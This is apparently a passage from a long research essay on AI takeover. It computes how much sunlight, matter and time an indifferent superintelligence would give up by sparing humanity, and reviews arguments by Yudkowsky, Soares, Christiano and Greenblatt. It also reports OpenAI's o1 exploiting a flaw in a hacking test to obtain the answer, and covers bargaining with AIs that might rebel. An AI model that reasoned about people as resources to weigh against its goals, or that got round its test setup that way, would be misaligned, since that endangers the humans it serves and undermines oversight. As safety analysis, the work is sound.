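Supplying a person's air takes less growing area than supplying their food. *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization for Exploration* describes a NASA test in the 1990s in which a wheat crop supplied one person's air for 15 days. From their work on BIOS-3, Salisbury and colleagues estimated that 13 square metres of plants could supply all of a person's oxygen and water but only 35 percent of their food. Supplying all the food, including some animal products, would take 56 square metres.

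The tests broadly support the figure of 56 square metres per person. Dividing the crop area by the share of food grown gives about 42 square metres per person for each Lunar Palace run and for the last BIOS-3 run. Growing all the food would take more than that, because the crews of BIOS-3 and the longer Lunar Palace run relied on outside supplies mainly for meat, which takes more space to produce than plant food. But the same calculation gives 118 square metres for the Shenzhen test, so 56 is a target for a well-run habitat.

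The choice of crops also matters. *The EDEN ISS mobile test facility microbiome changes by cleaning and continued* (Gaiser, Beblo-Vranesevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a greenhouse in Antarctica with 12.5 square metres of crops, which produced 316 kilograms of food in its last season. The harvest was mostly vegetables such as cucumbers, tomatoes and lettuce. At roughly 200 kilocalories per kilogram, it held enough energy to feed one person for a month.

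At 56 square metres each, a million people would need 56 square kilometres of crops, a little less than the area of Manhattan. 8.2 billion people would need about 460,000 square kilometres, which is roughly the size of Sweden, or 0.3 percent of all land. If everyone had as much space as the crew of Biosphere 2, their habitats would cover 13 million square kilometres, or almost 9 percent of all land.

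### Power, walls and spare parts

Floor area leaves out the lamps' power supply. Salisbury and colleagues estimated that a person's 56 square metres of plants need 8.5 kilowatts of usable light. Good LED lamps turn about 65 percent of their electricity into such light, so they would draw:

8.5 kilowatts ÷ 0.65 ≈ 13 kilowatts per person

That is about twice the power needed to grow wheat alone, because this diet includes vegetables, oil and some animal products. The old xenon lamps in BIOS-3 were much less efficient and drew about 400 kilowatts for the whole crew. Growing this diet under LED lamps for everyone alive would take 107 terawatts, about six times the world's energy production in 2019. The heat escaping from Earth's interior would supply less than half of this, even if power stations could capture all of it and turn it into electricity without losses.

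However, 107 terawatts is only 0.06 percent of the sunlight that Earth intercepts, and less than a thousandth of the 123,000 terawatts that an open Earth must absorb.

The lamps would also keep the habitat warm, since they would release more than 200 watts of heat for each square metre of crops. A thick, well-insulated roof might lose only 40 watts per square metre even if the air outside were 260 °C colder, so the habitat would need cooling more than heating. BIOS-3 used river water to cool its lamps.

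The walls are a bigger problem if the planet goes completely dark. By the balance equation used for the climate, Earth's surface would cool towards 36 kelvins (−237 °C) with only the heat from its interior. Nitrogen freezes at 63 kelvins, so most of the atmosphere would end up on the ground as frost. Outside air would then no longer balance the air pressure inside a habitat, which pushes on each square metre of roof with a force equal to the weight of about 10 tonnes.

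A glass building like Biosphere 2 could not withstand that. Five metres of soil on the roof could balance it. Covering the crops and a small home would take about 700 tonnes of soil per person, 16 times the weight of the buildings, roads and goods a person needs for a decent life on an open Earth. For everyone alive, that would be about one part in a billion of Earth's mass. A lighter steel shell could also hold the air in, and the inhabitants could lower the pressure by removing some of the nitrogen, though Ellery warns that this makes fires more dangerous.

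Repairs would add a steady demand for parts. On the International Space Station, supplying each litre of drinking water uses up 0.21 kilograms of filters and other disposable hardware, according to Verbeelen and colleagues. At three litres a day, one person would use up 230 kilograms a year, about three times their own weight. A habitat on the ground could use heavier equipment that lasts longer and recycle the old parts. But LED lamps typically last about 50,000 hours, so a farm that kept them on all the time would have to replace each lamp about every six years.

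### What a smaller population saves

Some needs rise with each additional person, while others are nearly the same for a thousand people as for a billion:

total need = fixed need + need per person × number of people

The amount of food, drinking water and oxygen needed depends almost entirely on how many people there are. A million people could get their food energy from about 660 square kilometres of average wheat fields if they wasted nothing, or 730 if they lost a tenth of the grain. An open climate is a fixed need, because the planet has to absorb the same amount of sunlight however many people live on it.

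| People | Wheat fields outdoors (square kilometres) | Sunlight an open Earth must absorb | Crops in sealed habitats (square kilometres) | Power for their lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 123,000 terawatts | 0.056 | 13 megawatts |
| 1 million | 730 | 123,000 terawatts | 56 | 13 gigawatts |
| 8.2 billion | 6 million | 123,000 terawatts | 460,000 | 107 terawatts |

An AI that wanted Earth's sunlight would therefore save almost nothing by keeping fewer people alive outdoors, but in sealed habitats it would save 13 kilowatts for each person it did not keep alive.

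A society also needs people who can make steel, glass, medicines, bearings and electronics, and many factories cannot shrink in proportion to the population they serve. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced computer chips, has more than 40,000 employees and about 5,000 suppliers. A society of a million might have half a million workers, who would also have to grow food, teach, nurse and build. It probably could not copy today's electronics industry, let alone every other industry a modern economy depends on.

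A small population might be able to do without modern industry by using older, simpler technology, and a large stock of spare parts would give people time to develop it. That would be easier on an open Earth, where a village can farm with iron tools, than in a sealed habitat, where people suffocate if the power stays off. Sealed habitats need much less land and sunlight, but they take more industry to run. Even a small group could live in one if an AI ran the factories and supplied the parts, but only for as long as the AI kept doing so.

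In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that an independent settlement on Mars would need at least 110 people. He compared the hours of work the settlers could do with the hours survival would take. Larger groups do better because many people can share one workshop or oxygen plant. The result is only as reliable as his estimates of how long each job takes, and nobody has built a settlement to check them.

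### The smallest population that could last

A population can also be too small for genetic reasons. In a small group, chance removes genetic variety, because some people have no children and parents pass on only half their genes to each child. Geneticists calculate how much variety remains as:

share of variety left = (1 − 1 ÷ 2N)^t

Here t is the number of generations and N is the effective population, the size of an idealised group that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. N is usually well below the actual number of people, because some never have children and family sizes differ. With an effective population of 50, about 37 percent of the variety remains after 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years. With 500, 90 percent remains, and with 5,000, 99 percent. As variety falls, people are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents.

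Conservation biologists long used a rule of thumb that a species needs an effective population of at least 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep its ability to adapt. In *Genetics in conservation management* (2014), Richard Frankham and colleagues argued for doubling both numbers, to 100 and 1,000. If the effective population is a tenth of the actual one, as it often is in wild animals, a species would need 1,000 and 10,000 individuals to meet those thresholds.

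Estimates of how few people could sustain a population come mostly from studies of starship voyages lasting many generations. In *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space journey towards Proxima Centauri b* (2018), Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a journey of 6,300 years. Their program tracked each person's birth, children and death, included random accidents, and repeated the voyage many times. When they banned all inbreeding, a crew that started with 25 couples died out in about half of the runs, while a crew of 98 survived in every run.

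Cameron Smith's estimate is more than a hundred times larger. In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), he concluded that a voyage of only about five generations should start with 14,000 to 44,000 people. He recommended 40,000, including 23,400 of reproductive age.

The two studies differ mainly in their standard of success and in how tightly the crew is controlled. Marin and Beluffi asked whether the crew would die out under strict rules. Each year the ship's managers would decide how many children the crew could have, and would forbid relatives to have children together. Smith wanted the travellers to stay healthy and keep most of the genetic variety they started with. The lower figure is therefore a minimum for a community that keeps detailed family records and obeys the same rules for more than 200 generations, which is far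 longer than any human institution has lasted.

Frozen sperm, eggs and embryos could reduce the number further, because a freezer can hold more genetic variety than the people of a town. The minimum lasting population would then depend less on genetic variety than on how many people are needed to run the habitat, raise the children and recover from a fire or an epidemic. A group of 98 that lost half its adults might no longer have anyone who could repair the air system. Several separate habitats would be safer than one, because a single leak or crop disease could not reach them all.

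## What leaving people their share would cost an AI

The cost of sparing people is what an AI gives up by leaving them what they need, as a share of all it could otherwise obtain:

cost of sparing = resources given up ÷ all the resources the AI could otherwise have

The fraction of its resources that an AI would give up for people depends on how far it has expanded, because expansion enormously increases its total resources. It also depends on what the AI spares, since leaving a living planet means giving up far more than keeping people alive in shelters.

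### Earth's slice of the sunlight

Earth's share of the solar output is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

π × 6,378² ÷ (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky treats this share, 4.5 parts in ten billion, as what an AI would give up by leaving a hole in a Dyson swarm so that Earth keeps its sunlight. That is the correct share for the light that lands on Earth, but a hole covering only that fraction of the swarm would leave the planet almost dark, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth and daylight comes from every part of its face. If the collectors orbited at 0.4 of Earth's distance from the Sun, roughly where Mercury is, only about one part in 27,000 of the Sun's disc would be visible from Earth through the hole.

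For everyone on the day side to see the whole Sun, the hole must be nearly as wide as the Sun itself:

hole radius = 0.6 × 696,000 + 0.4 × 6,378 ≈ 420,000 kilometres

share of the swarm = π × 420,000² ÷ (4π × 59,800,000²) ≈ 1.2 × 10^-5

So giving Earth a clear view of the Sun would mean leaving out about 1 part in 100,000 of the swarm, or 27,000 times the first figure. The hole would be smaller if the collectors were closer to Earth. At 0.9 of Earth's distance from the Sun, it would take up 8 parts in 100 million of the swarm, but a complete swarm there would need five times as many collectors.

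The hole also has to move. *Welfare biology and AI*, a forum essay, describes the line from the Sun to Earth as a thin needle and suggests keeping collectors off the paths that cross it. But collectors at 0.4 times Earth's distance from the Sun orbit it every 92 days, so they keep overtaking Earth. One that travelled in the same plane and direction as Earth would have to turn edge-on for up to seven hours about every four months.

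A ring left permanently empty along Earth's orbital path would avoid the need for timing, but it would give up much more collecting area. The ring would be 840,000 kilometres tall, which is 0.7 percent of the swarm's width and therefore 0.7 percent of its area. It would also be hard to keep empty. Any collector in an ordinary orbit tilted to Earth's crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each lap, so the collectors would have to turn edge-on there or hover on the pressure of sunlight.

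Most of the light that passes through a moving hole misses Earth, and the AI could catch it further out. The beam would be about 4 million kilometres across at Earth's distance. Covering that area, except for Earth itself, would take 0.03 percent more collectors and bring the loss of light back towards 4.5 parts in ten billion.

An AI could also leave no hole in its Dyson sphere and light Earth artificially. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a forum question, includes the suggestion that an AI kind enough to leave Earth alone could probably redirect sunlight to it using few resources. Earth needs to absorb about 123,000 terawatts. If lamps or lasers delivered a quarter of the solar energy collected to power them, this would take about 1.3 billionths of the Sun's output.

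None of this is necessary until the swarm is large. *Welfare biology and AI* gives a building schedule in which Earth's sunlight hardly changes for 27 years, drops by a few percent in the next year and mostly disappears in the last two or three years. A swarm that blocked 1 percent of the sun's light in every direction would cool Earth by about 1.7 °C but would collect 22 million times as much sunlight as Earth receives.

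### Heat from the swarm

An AI that left a hole in its swarm of solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth could still overheat the planet, because the swarm has to radiate its waste heat into space. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly outwards, Earth would receive about as much infrared from it as it now receives in sunlight. With ordinary sunlight still arriving through the hole, the total would roughly double. If temperature rises with the fourth root of the incoming energy, Earth's average surface temperature would be roughly 69 °C.

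Peters (2025) concluded in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that if a sphere of solar panels were built around the Sun, life could continue on Earth only if the sphere extended beyond Earth's orbit. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* adds that small spheres closer to the Sun can become too hot for their panels to work well. Peters prefers a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4 percent of the Sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

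Such a swarm needs no hole because Earth is inside it, but it needs more material, since a complete sphere at that distance has 28 times the area of one at 0.4 AU. The AI might instead keep the swarm close to the Sun and direct its heat away from Earth. The collectors facing Earth, about 30 percent of the total at any moment, would then need shields or carefully angled radiators. Keeping Earth habitable would therefore take more than leaving a hole in the swarm.

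### Rock and metal

Earth has 51 percent of the mass of the four rocky planets, Venus 41 percent, Mars 5 percent and Mercury 3 percent. An AI that wanted all the rock and metal in the inner solar system would give up about half of it by leaving Earth intact. That share is about a billion times larger than Earth's share of the sunlight.

An AI wouldn't need Earth's matter to collect the Sun's energy. A complete swarm of collectors around the Sun, at 0.4 times Earth's distance from it, would weigh about 4.5 × 10^22 kilograms if each square metre weighed a kilogram. That is 14 percent of Mercury's mass. Peters's design is heavier and uses 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon. Venus holds more than five times that amount if it is about 15 percent silicon, as Earth is.

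Earth is also expensive to take apart, because its gravity holds it together. For a planet of even density, the energy needed to pull all its matter away is:

3 × G × mass² ÷ (5 × radius) ≈ 2.2 × 10^32 joules

Here G is the gravitational constant. All the sunlight that reaches Earth would take about 40 million years to supply that much energy, while a complete swarm could supply it in a week. Taking Mercury apart would need less than a hundredth as much. An AI would therefore have good reason to start with Mercury, asteroids and the Moon. Earth's interior would become useful only after the AI had captured a large share of the Sun's output.

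Earth's share of the available matter falls to about 0.2 percent if the AI can also use the giant planets, and to 3 parts in a million if it can mine the Sun. One reader of the MIRI essay guessed that Earth makes up no more of the planets' mass than national parks do of Earth's land. Another objected that the comparison changes if the land is weighted by its economic productivity. That objection applies to the planets too, because an AI might have much less use for the giant planets' hydrogen than for iron.

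Keeping everyone alive would take very little of the rocky planets' matter. On a completely dark planet, people would need heavy habitats with 700 tonnes of soil over each person, but even housing everyone this way would use only 5 parts in ten billion of the rocky planets' mass.

### What a delay would cost

An AI that plans to spread beyond the solar system may care more about lost time than about lost sunlight or rock. Distant galaxies are moving away as space expands, and each year some of them pass beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth later. Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the reachable region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or about 3 galaxies out of 20 billion.

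Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, guessed in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by "more like a month than a year". He estimated that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. He thought climate damage from rapid industrial growth mattered much more than a Dyson swarm.

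Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach.

Ord's rate makes it possible to check whether these delays and shares agree:

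| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 part in a trillion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 3 years | 3 parts in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 part in a billion |

The estimates do agree. Christiano's range of shares corresponds to delays of between two days and five years, and a month falls near the middle on a logarithmic scale. Greenblatt's limit of a billionth would allow five years. But the delays are guesses, and Ord's calculation doesn't estimate how long it would take to protect people.

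The speed of the AI's spacecraft makes little difference to these shares. Ord found that craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as craft near light speed, but a delay would reduce both amounts by almost the same proportion. He assumes that the expansion of space will continue to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, and the limits could be different if it doesn't.

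An AI that stayed in the solar system would have a similar loss for a different reason. The Sun will shine for roughly 5 billion more years, so if the AI waited a year to collect its light, it would lose about one part in 5 billion of what remained.

Even these tiny shares represent large amounts of resources. A month's delay would put about a quarter of a galaxy, containing more than ten billion stars, out of reach. An AI might also value early resources more than later ones. If it valued resources 5 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the total value it could get by about 0.4 percent, more than a hundred million times Ord's share. Greenblatt points out that such an impatient AI would also have less to gain from taking over and more reason to make a deal with people.

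### An example with yearly doubling

How long the delay lasts depends on how fast industry grows and how well it works in space. Suppose an AI begins with 20 terawatts and doubles its industry every year. It reaches 2,000 terawatts, the rough waste-heat ceiling for an open Earth, in about 6.6 years. Up to that point, protecting the climate from waste heat need not slow it at all. An AI that didn't care about the climate could then keep growing on Earth. Suppose it went on to 174,000 terawatts, as much power as the planet receives from the Sun. That would take another 6.4 doublings, which an AI that protected the climate would have to achieve in space:

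delay ≈ 6.4 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth)

If factories grew as fast in space as on Earth, there would be no delay. If doubling took 18 months in space, the delay would be 3.2 years and the AI would lose 6 parts in ten billion of the reachable universe. If doubling took two years, the delay would be 6.4 years and the AI would lose 1.3 parts in a billion. Faster growth in both places would shorten the delay. If industry doubled every month on Earth and every two months in space, the delay would be only about six months.

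This leaves out the resources that both AIs would eventually need to launch their first machines. It also assumes that the protective AI could reach 2,000 terawatts without taking over farmland, which would be difficult if it relied on ground-based solar panels.

In a discussion below his notes, Greenblatt estimated that leaving Earth undamaged and moving more of the growth into space would delay an AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. The example gives similar delays unless growth in space is much slower than on Earth. A commenter on *On eating the sun* also said that an AI's main loss from leaving people alone would come from not turning Earth into an industrial base at once.

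### The planet, people's bodies or copies of their minds

Greenblatt ranks three ways of sparing people by the resources each would take. Preserving Earth would take the most, though he expects it to need less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people physically alive in shelters would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs, called uploads, would take the least, and he thinks it might need about a trillionth. At Ord's rate, that is equivalent to a two-day delay.

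The AI would give up less by sheltering people than by leaving them the planet, because it could build the shelters late. Greenblatt suggests that it could expand at full speed until it had enough industry, then build the shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and resume expanding. Lamps to grow everyone's food would need 107 terawatts. That is more than five times the AI's power at the start of the yearly-doubling example, but only 5 percent of its power at the waste-heat ceiling and 3 parts in 10^13 once it had the Sun's whole output.

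It is less clear how much the burden on an AI would differ between shelters and uploads. When a reader questioned the difference, Greenblatt replied that the main burden in both cases is the delay from rounding people up, and that the two delays seemed comparable. Nobody can yet scan a human brain and run it as a program, so there are no measurements of what uploading would require.

People also disagree about whether an upload survives as the same person. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent as death unless that person would accept it on reflection. Another reader pointed out that many people, including many religious believers, might find uploading more frightening than dying. They would not see uploading, the option that needs the fewest resources, as sparing anyone.

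By the estimate in a further comment on Greenblatt's notes, keeping one person physically alive for one second would mean giving up as much computing as all of today's computers do in 3 billion years. The commenter allowed each person 8 tonnes of matter and assumed that an AI could turn it into a computer near the limits of physics. The estimate is so large because of how much computing such matter might do. Eight tonnes for each of 8.2 billion people is only about one part in 100 billion of Earth's mass.

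Living people might also interfere with the AI, so it would have to guard against them. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them reliably. Christiano agrees that this could matter to a weak AI. For a very powerful one, he thinks using much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against people would reduce the chance of serious trouble to much less than one in a billion.

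### While industry is still on Earth

All the tiny shares above apply to an AI that has already expanded into space or can count on doing so. While its industry is confined to Earth, it competes with people for power stations, land and water.

The fuel in Earth's living things would be very valuable to a new AI but have almost no value to an established one. In his essay, Soares recalls, from an old calculation, that burning the living things on a square metre of ground releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight falling there in a day. Over all land, that would run an industry of 20 terawatts for roughly 30 years, or one of 2,000 terawatts for about four months. The whole Sun gives off as much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

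The table shows how the AI's loss from leaving people their share changes with what it could otherwise have. The sealed habitats are the ones that would house everyone now alive.

| What the AI could otherwise have | Cost of sparing an open Earth | Cost of sealed habitats |
|---|---|---|
| Today's 20 terawatts | 20 percent, to give everyone a decent life | More than the total supply |
| 174,000 terawatts used on Earth | 99 percent, to stay below the waste-heat ceiling | 0.06 percent |
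| The whole solar output | About 1 part in 100,000 for a hole; near 1 part in a billion with redirected light | 3 parts in 10^13 |
| All the rock and metal of the inner planets | 51 percent | 5 parts in ten billion |
| All reachable galaxies | 1 part in 5 billion for each year of delay | 1 part in 60 billion for a month's delay |

An AI would give up the most by leaving Earth open at the stage in the second row, but it might pass through that stage quickly. If its power supply doubled every year, it would grow from 20 terawatts to the sun's whole output in 44 years. An AI that planned far ahead could treat the loss as a delay, while one that needed as much power as possible in the next few years would bear almost all of it.

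Today's AI systems are much closer to the first row. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that all data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. That is an average of 0.047 terawatts, or about 6 percent of the metabolic power of everyone alive. The agency expected the total to reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average power equal to the metabolic power of about a billion people.

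Data centres use much less land and water than farms do. Solar farms in sunny places typically produce 98 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year, so about 4,200 square kilometres of them could supply the electricity data centres used in 2024. Wheat fields to feed everyone alive would cover 6 million square kilometres. The agency put data centres' water use at about 560 billion litres a year, enough to give 31 million people 50 litres a day. Crops use about 15,000 times as much water as data centres do, though a data centre can still strain supplies in a dry area.

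Some companies plan to move computing into orbit, where it would compete less with people. Google announced in November 2025 that it aimed to launch two test satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. In an orbit with almost constant sunlight, about 140 square kilometres of panels that turned a quarter of the light into electricity could meet the data centres' 2024 electricity demand. That is a thirtieth of the area needed on the ground. The data centres would also need about 50 square kilometres of radiators at room temperature, because satellites can't cool themselves with air or water. Nearly all the heat would go into space instead of warming Earth, so orbital computing could grow far beyond the waste-heat ceiling.

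### Rival AIs

Competition could make even a short delay a serious disadvantage for an AI. Christiano notes that developing a few days faster barely changes the total resources available to a society of AIs, but it can give one of them a much larger share. In his 2023 comment, he thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every year, and each expects to end up with a share of the universe in proportion to its size. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its rival ends up 6 percent larger than it, and its own share falls from 50 percent to 48.6. It loses about 3 percent of what it would have had, which is more than a billion times what it would lose by pausing if it had no rival. If both industries doubled every month, the same pause would cut its share to a third. If the two went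 to war and the larger side was sure to win, the AI that paused could lose everything.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024), a forum discussion, includes a longer-term version of this concern. If many AIs build successors and compete for resources, those that are better at seizing resources will multiply, and later generations will inherit their behavior. An AI that left people a small share of its resources could then die out, even if the amount it gave up was too small to notice in a single year.

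AIs that could trust one another to pause together would avoid most of this loss, since none would gain an advantage over the others. Each would lose about one part in 60 billion by pausing for a month. But one reader of Soares's essay pointed out that AIs able to make such an agreement could also divide the universe among themselves and leave people out.

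## Why an indifferent AI would take the resources anyway

Sparing people might take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to give up even that much. An AI leaves a resource with people only if:

value it places on people having the resource > gain from using the resource − cost of taking it

For an indifferent AI, the left side of the inequality is zero by definition, so the AI takes the resource whenever it would gain more than it would lose by doing so, however small the difference. The AI's total wealth isn't in the inequality, but it can matter indirectly, because a rich AI may gain less from one more power station than a poor one would. The rich AI would still take the resource if that smaller gain exceeded the loss.

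The argument assumes that the AI has no concern for people, that it gains something from every extra unit of resources, that it can take what people have, and that it would gain more than it lost by taking it. Even a slight liking for people could outweigh a small enough gain, so the first assumption has to hold almost exactly. Someone who accepts it can still dispute the other three.

### A billionaire and 77 dollars

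In his 2024 essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about 170 billion dollars. Earth receives 4.54 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is:

170 billion dollars × 4.54 × 10^-10 ≈ 77 dollars

Yudkowsky was answering people who want faster AI development and say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares such an AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who would not miss a small sum but won't necessarily send it to anyone who asks. He argues that an AI would collect slightly less energy if it left a hole in its Dyson swarm to let sunlight reach Earth, and that it would have no reason to do so unless it cared about something that lives on Earth.

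He calls the analogy narrow. It doesn't imply that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could easily spend 77 dollars on a cookie if he wanted one, but his desire for it would explain the purchase far more than the size of his fortune would. Even if he spent his money at random, 77 dollars at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases. There are far more things than that to spend 77 dollars on, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

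The sum in the example is also too low if the AI leaves a hole in a swarm near Mercury's orbit. The hole would take up about 1 part in 100,000 of the swarm, equivalent to about $2 million of Arnault's money. The argument works with either sum because it depends only on the sum being greater than zero.

The $77 comparison gives no reason to think that an AI would be indifferent, and Yudkowsky says he argues for that separately. He also points out that an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them, since 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body running. So the comparison defeats the argument for safety that relies on size alone. It is poor evidence about how rich and powerful minds behave in general, since many rich people give small parts of their fortunes to strangers.

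### Earth as well as space

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI could harvest both the Sun and Earth's living things. He is answering the objection that an AI would find far more energy and metal in space than on Earth. In his view, harvesting living things is worthwhile if they hold more energy than the AI would use to get it, however much more the Sun holds.

Soares and Yudkowsky use chimpanzees as an example in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on their book's website. People have plenty of land without the chimpanzees' forests, and many try to protect the animals. Chimpanzees are endangered anyway because others want land and timber and can clear a forest without giving up anything they already have.

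That is true of an AI that can build as many machines as it likes. But while machines are scarce, a machine that is clearing a forest can't be building a solar farm or mining an asteroid. The AI then has to choose, and using Earth's living things may be a low priority.

### Living matter as fuel

Soares's estimate that living things hold about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight came from a calculation he hadn't done for years. Published estimates make it possible to check this. *The Woody Planet* gives the carbon in all living things as 550 billion tonnes, of which plants hold about 450 billion. Dried living matter weighs about twice as much as its carbon, the conversion that *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes* uses, and dry wood releases roughly 18 billion joules per tonne when it burns:

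550 billion tonnes × 2 × 18 billion joules per tonne ≈ 2.0 × 10^22 joules

Nearly all plants by weight grow on land. They hold an average of about 109 million joules per square metre of land, and a typical square metre receives about 16 million joules of sunlight a day, so the plants hold about seven days' sunlight. Soares's figure of ten fits better if the AI wants electricity. Solar panels turn about 20 percent of sunlight into electricity, while a wood-fired power station converts about a third of its heat, so burning the plants would produce about as much electricity as solar panels covering the same land would in 11 days.

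The average hides large differences between places. Forests hold close to 80 percent of living matter on a little under a third of the land, so a square metre of forest holds about 20 days' sunlight, and a square metre of bare desert holds almost none. Over Earth's whole surface, including the oceans, the ratio falls to about 2.4. Compared with all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, the total is:

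2.0 × 10^22 joules ÷ (1.74 × 10^17 watts × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.3 days

An AI that already collected most of Earth's sunlight would therefore gain the equivalent of a little over a day of sunlight by burning every living thing on the planet. Human bodies hold 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, according to *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2*, and burning that carbon would release as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in about 12 seconds.

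People already run power stations on wood, so forests pass Soares's test of yielding more energy than they take to harvest. Fresh wood is about half water, but evaporating that water would use only about an eighth of the heat from burning the wood. Bacteria are less likely to pass, because many live scattered through rock deep underground. An AI that needed fuel quickly might prefer coal, oil and gas, which are concentrated and mostly dry. They contain 941 billion tonnes of carbon, 1.7 times as much as all living things.

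Burning all living things would also add about 260 parts per million of carbon dioxide to air that now contains 430. People would lose their crops long before the warming took full effect. Soares doesn't think the AI would need to burn anything to kill people, because everything on Earth would freeze if the AI took the sunlight.

### Whether more always brings a gain

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals would give an agent reason to seek resources and power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a convergent goal as one that an agent with randomly generated goals would be more likely than not to pursue.

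This leaves open how many resources the agent would pursue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. Showing that AIs would be a catastrophe for humanity requires defending the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to fill this gap on the page about whether an AI can be satisfied. They describe the desire for oxygen as satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can fully meet it. A diver who runs short of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but someone with enough air doesn't stockpile more. People's wish to improve the world is much harder to satisfy. A person with both preferences can still use more resources after getting enough air, so a single insatiable preference makes the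 whole set insatiable.

An AI with many preferences would therefore have to be satiable in every one of them. Suppose it had 100, each with a 95 percent chance of being satiable:

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

The AI would have less than a 1 percent chance of having all its preferences satisfied. This calculation assumes the preferences are independent, which is doubtful because the same training would shape all of them. A large and messy collection of preferences might also include some concern for people, and then the first premise would fail even if the second held.

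Yudkowsky and Soares add that a simple goal can be insatiable too. An AI that only wanted to paint a particular car red could spend more energy making sure the car really was red. It could then build defences against anyone who might repaint the car, including aliens who might arrive millions of years later.

The AI's wish for certainty never disappears, but it can become extremely weak. If each unit of resources halved the AI's remaining doubt about the car, 40 units would reduce the doubt to about one part in a trillion, and the next unit would add only half a trillionth to its confidence. Taking that unit from people would not be worthwhile if doing so carried even a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing the car. The wish for defence might not weaken as fast, because the AI can't know how strong its future opponents will be.

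The outcome also depends on how much a satiable AI needs. An AI that wanted only the output of a nuclear power plant could have it without disturbing the climate, but one that wanted a few solar systems would still begin its work on Earth, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "ground zero". If it didn't care about people, it could make the planet uninhabitable before it had enough.

### Lazy AIs

A lazy AI might not take everything, even if taking more would bring it some gain. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that its laziness would last. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine a very lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant. Building the servant may be the easiest way to get everything done, and the servant has no reason to be lazy. *Can we just make it lazy?* gives the technical version of this argument, about a "satisficing" AI that stops once a result is good enough.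 Such an AI would have no objection to building, or becoming, one that never stops.

This shows that a lazy AI could create a tireless one, but not that it would. Building a powerful new mind may be more trouble than doing a modest job directly, and the new mind might interfere with whatever the lazy one wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares say their main reason is more general. They think a planner that keeps pushing on the world has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little and then stops. They base this on past research into the problem and have no experiment on a superintelligence to confirm it.

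Commercial pressure is easier to observe. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* says that AI companies have retrained models that acted lazily to make them push harder. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky describes a 2024 hacking exercise in which the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a separate flaw in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that revealed the answer. Yudkowsky attributes this persistence to training that rewarded the model for solving hard problems, which taught it to notice errors and try other routes.

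He also thinks a single AI could use up the sunlight. If an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. A world full of easygoing AIs would stay safe only if nobody built a different kind, or if the easygoing ones were willing and able to stop that kind.

### Paying an AI not to take everything

In 2026, researchers proposed giving AIs preferences that would make them cheap to bargain with. The most detailed proposal is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. They want companies to train AIs so that each additional dollar means less to them than the last. Their example is an AI that values wealth as:

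value = 1 − e^(−0.01 × dollars)

The value rises quickly at first and never passes 1, even if the AI owns the universe. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Suppose it also thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people would pay it what they promised. It prefers the payment if:

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01 × payment)) > 0.50

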